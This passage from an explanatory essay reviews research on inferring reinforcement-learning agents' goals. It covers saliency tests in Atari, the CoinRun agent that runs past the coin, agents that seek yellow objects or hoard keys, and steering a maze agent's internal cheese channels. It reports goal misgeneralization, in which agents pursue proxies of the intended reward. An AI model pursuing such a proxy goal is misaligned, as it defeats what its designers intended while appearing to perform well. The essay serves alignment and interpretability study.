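A value of 0 means the agent did as well as before, and −1 means it scored nothing. An agent that fell from 400 points to 20 would get −0.95. With the new colours, the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell close to −1 at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any group, so not every change to the picture lowered the DQN agents' scores.

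The score display therefore mattered to an Amidar agent but not to these Breakout agents. Both results can be right, since the score is a useful marker of progress along Amidar's fixed course but a poor one in Breakout, where the ball bounces around. The low totals for A2C are also interesting because Atrey and colleagues used A2C for their Breakout agent. An agent that plays equally well whatever colour the bricks are may not be using information about the bricks much, so it would be unlikely to dig tunnels deliberately. But it could also have learned to recognise bricks by their shape or position.

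Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls and gave agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one. The agents mostly went for the ball that had attracted more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference. Agents that had never been rewarded for the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes went after it. In this experiment, the saliency maps correctly indicated behaviour that no one would have expected from the reward function.

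The claims that succeeded here are simpler than the ones that failed. The totals can suggest that an agent relies on bricks, but not that it recognises a half-finished tunnel, which is a relation between the remaining bricks, or that it detects when an enemy is close. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to define the objects beforehand, and that relations such as distance and speed are difficult to label.

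*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an alternative to saliency maps, citing the concern that they can suggest misleading, non-causal explanations. Its agents are made of sub-agents, each of which learns from a single causal part of the situation, so the explanation comes from how the agent learned rather than from later analysis.

Maier and colleagues want to test explanation methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They draw on a 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The patterns they found with these tools looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. The Atari console uses a cheaper version of the same chip. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the whole console in software that supports the gradient calculations behind many saliency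 maps, and their version matched the original in every pixel and every byte of memory across 64 games.

With this console, a researcher could use a saliency method to identify which part of the machine produced a given pixel, then check the answer. So far Maier and colleagues have shown only that such tests are feasible, using the path from the joystick to the screen as an example. The gradients are approximations, because the real machine works in discrete steps and has no gradients. The tests also rely on knowing how the console works, which doesn't tell researchers how the agent playing on it works. A method that passed would deserve more trust, but testing a claim that a trained network is aiming at a tunnel would still require moving the tunnel and watching where the ball goes.

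## Whether agents pursue the same goal when the game is changed

Most of the saliency experiments measured how the saliency map changed when the game was changed, but to test a claim about an agent's goal, researchers have to watch how it plays. They find two goals that both fit the agent's moves in training, build levels where those goals would lead to different moves, and see which one the agent follows. More footage of the ordinary game can't replace this test, as the Bayesian example of the dots along the walls showed.

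### Running past the coin

The best-known test is the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which first appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their paper. The agent had trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many to master by memorising a few sequences of moves, and its only reward came from the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random reachable places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, though it sometimes bumped into the coin on the way.

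These accidents make the number of coins collected a poor guide to the agent's goal. When *CoinRun* repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

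Small changes to the training levels can greatly change the result. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As this share rose, the agents skipped the coin less often in the test, and even 2% brought a large improvement. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent learned to get the coin wherever it was if coins in training could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level. On ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, a viewer would probably see little difference between such an agent and one that only runs right.

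Langosco and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is unfair to call the original agent's behaviour a failure, since its training never separated the two goals. They reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard.

### Lost competence or a different goal

An agent that misses the coin may simply have become bad at the game. Unfamiliar levels can confuse a network, and a confused agent gets the same score of zero as one that is competently doing something else. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of failure separately:

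| What the agent does in the changed level | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end | Lost competence |
| Misses the coin and reaches the end | A different goal |
| Gets the coin | Either the intended goal or an accident |

The second kind of failure is informative because an agent that had forgotten how to play would rarely reach the end of the level. *coinrun videos*, a web page of randomly selected recordings, shows an agent that still dodges monsters and obstacles as it goes past the coin, then runs out of time with no reward. By contrast, Atrey and colleagues had no alternative goal to compare their Amidar agent's play with when it did worse with a false score display, so the drop could have come from confusion alone.

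Langosco and colleagues also tried a more formal test, using a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. An "agent" heads for some square but occasionally moves at random. A "device" has a fixed response to whatever is directly in front of it, such as a wall, and also makes occasional random moves. If the two explanations start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives:

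P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The middle columns below give the negative logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | Fit as an agent | Fit as a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
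| Wanders at random unless it meets a familiar route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classes the path to the wrong place as goal-directed and the random wandering as not. But these were clear-cut cases, because the researchers generated the paths with rules they had written, not with trained networks. They acknowledge that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in complex games. For CoinRun itself, they counted outcomes instead.

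### The wall at the end of the level

An agent that tries to "reach the end of the level" might still be heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or it might just be moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%.

The critic's estimate of future reward, however, was highest when the agent was touching the wall and had not yet passed through. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

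The same network's actions therefore suggest the goal "move right", while its predictions suggest "get to the wall". Inferring the goal from the critic would have led people to wrongly expect the agent to stop. Saliency maps of the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but Langosco and colleagues write that the maps alone couldn't rule out some role for the coin. To do that, they needed to compare images with and without the coin.

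### Yellow stars and spare keys

Agents can also mistakenly learn to pursue a feature of an object, rather than a direction as in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from sometimes getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star. A viewer of the training footage would probably have called it a gem collector, which defines its goal by shape, but the footage was equally consistent with an agent that goes to yellow things.

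In a third game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

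Here the agent had come to pursue a means to the reward for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this is more likely when the means comes up more often than the reward, as keys do compared with opened chests. The attempts to reach the inventory are harder to classify, because they fit the goal of collecting keys but also show that the agent couldn't tell a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had.

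### What readers expected of a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related agent trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five area in the corner.

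Before publishing any results, Alex Turner, one of the researchers, asked readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under his online name, TurnTrout. Turner favours "shard theory", the theory that training gives a network several drives that become active in different situations, rather than one overall goal. The team had also recorded its own predictions to guard against hindsight bias.

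Readers had to predict what the agent would do when the cheese was elsewhere and which features of a maze would affect its choice. They also gave probabilities for statements about the network. Several questions were about "decision squares", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate.

Most who described the behaviour expected the agent to head for the top right but turn aside for cheese nearby. They disagreed much more about what this behaviour meant. Four readers put a number on the possibility that the network had a single goal that it planned towards:

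| Reader | A single goal | Several goals, depending on context | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

These readers were a small, self-selected group, and another respondent had already talked to the team about its results, so we can't infer from their answers what researchers in general believed. The answers do show that people with the same facts about an agent's training could predict similar behaviour and still hold very different mental models.

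### What the maze agent did

The team describes its work in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a blog post that shares its title with the later paper. In mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 69.1% of the time, so "It goes to the corner" would have been a poor description of its behaviour. Its behaviour also wasn't random. In the paper's analysis of about 5,000 mazes, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with nearly two-fifths fewer errors.

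The blog post used four distances. One reader had given a probability that each would have an effect in a particular direction, so the forecasts can be compared with the results. A negative coefficient means a longer distance made the agent less likely to go to the cheese.

| Distance | Reader's probability that a shorter distance favours the cheese | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | 90% | −2.786 |
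| Decision square to cheese, along the path | 73% | −1.084 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | −0.623 |
| Decision square to top-right corner, straight line | 35% | +1.326 |

The reader leaned toward the correct answer on all four, while the researchers got the last one wrong. They had expected the agent to favour the cheese more when the decision was close to the corner, as in training, and wrote that the result confused them. But this is weak evidence that the reader understood the agent better, because that coefficient changed sign when the researchers looked at the distance on its own, and the paper's main analysis kept only the other three, which had robust effects.

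The straight-line distance to the cheese is more revealing. The agent was more attracted to cheese that was close on the screen, even after the researchers allowed for walking distance. An efficient planner would care only about the length of the path, since the agent can't walk through walls. Turner had predicted the effect of straight-line distance before the project began, but a viewer who imagined solving the maze would have had little reason to expect it.

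The researchers expected to find that the agent had one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and they dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later realised this was a mistake, because in some mazes the agent went to neither place. They still think it has some kind of top-right goal, but describe its goals as richer than those two. Five readers had shared the original expectation, and had given probabilities of 60% to 85% that the team would find at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner.

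Writing down predictions didn't prevent this error, but it made the error easier to notice. One commenter had warned that people can explain away a wrong forecast and keep the assumptions they like best, and suggested also writing down in advance what to expect if a particular assumption were false. The researchers could have decided beforehand how many trips to neither place would count against the two-goal account.

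The conclusion that the network has no single goal also calls for caution. The researchers who judged the outcome also wrote the question, and they favoured a theory that predicted the answer. A single reward for being near the corner, with a bonus for cheese, might produce many of the same choices. Turner and colleagues showed statistically that the choices depend on the maze, but "several goals" is only one way to describe that dependence.

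### Steering the agent from inside

Mini and colleagues also looked for the cheese goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high values at the location of the cheese, and these values moved when the cheese did.

To check this, they ran the agent in one maze but replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though other information in them also has some effect.

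The researchers then set one number in a channel to a high value, and the agent often went to the matching place and ignored the real cheese. Five readers had estimated the chance that the team could easily send the agent to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by changing no more than 0.01% of the network's internal values. Their answers ranged from 1% to 40%. The number the researchers changed was one of 32,768 in its layer, or about 0.003%. The team measured success differently, so the forecasts can't be scored exactly, but most readers had probably expected steering to take more changes than this.

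Altering the channels gave only partial control over where the agent went. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability per step that the agent would follow the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 with one altered channel and 0.695 with all 11. An agent with a constant probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time. The edits worked best when the chosen square was near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

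Even when an edit works, people can disagree about what the researchers found. One commenter asked why they called the channel part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might only encode where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told that the food is in another room will go there, but their goal hasn't changed. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the parts of the network that draw the agent to a place, including the signal for the cheese's position. The edit does change the agent's motivation under that definition, but the commenter's description seems at least as good if "goal" has its everyday meaning.

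A follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), examined the network's last convolutional layer, where many channels corresponded to a direction, such as up or right. These channels pointed to the cheese when it was in the familiar area, but often pointed to the top-right corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

### Pong and simplified Atari games

Similar problems can go unnoticed in familiar games. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots, which have to pass information through concepts that people can read, including relations between objects. They used these agents to find and fix what they call a "previously unknown misalignment problem" in Pong, which researchers had studied for years.

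Suppose the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball up and down. An agent could then position its own paddle by tracking either the ball or the opponent, and a viewer would naturally assume it was tracking the ball. A researcher could find out which by hiding the opponent or holding it still while the ball moved normally. An agent that relied on the opponent would start to miss, but it would still aim to return the ball. The viewer would therefore have been wrong about which object the agent was tracking, but not necessarily about its goal.

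Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested such changes more widely. They used HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games that *HackAtari* (2024) also presents. Most robustness tests make a game harder, which lowers people's scores too, but Blüml and colleagues made the games simpler. They report that agents of several kinds did far worse on these versions, "contrary to humans", and conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

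When these agents fail at a simplified version of a game, the failure can't be explained by the task becoming harder. We can safely assume that a person who plays a game well will manage an easier version, and people make the mistake of extending that assumption to these agents.

A large drop in score doesn't show that an agent has a different goal. The agent might play badly because its network depends on some detail that the simpler version of the game removes. To show a different goal, the researchers would have to find something else that the agent still does reliably, as the CoinRun agent still reached the end of the level.

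### When no goal fits

An agent may sometimes have no goal. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent has a behavioral objective only if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. They base this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. By this definition, an agent that moves at random has no objective, and one that moves at random only in unfamiliar levels has an objective in some levels but not in others.

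This standard also rules out the after-the-fact explanations that Baker and colleagues warned about, since adding stops to fit one path won't predict the next. The maze agent is a borderline case because three distances predict its choice between cheese and corner fairly well but don't help predict its behavior in mazes where it goes to neither.

An agent can show that it has a different goal only if it still plays competently after the game changes, and that depends partly on how varied its training was. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition, because an agent trained on too few situations tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail as soon as something changes. Their agents trained on 100,000 different levels. An agent trained on an Atari game sees nearly the same board every time, and Tosch and colleagues' Amidar agent seemed to have memorised the paths of its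 enemies. If an agent like that fails when the game is changed, it is more likely to have lost competence than to be pursuing a different goal, so we may learn little from the experiment about which goal it had been pursuing.
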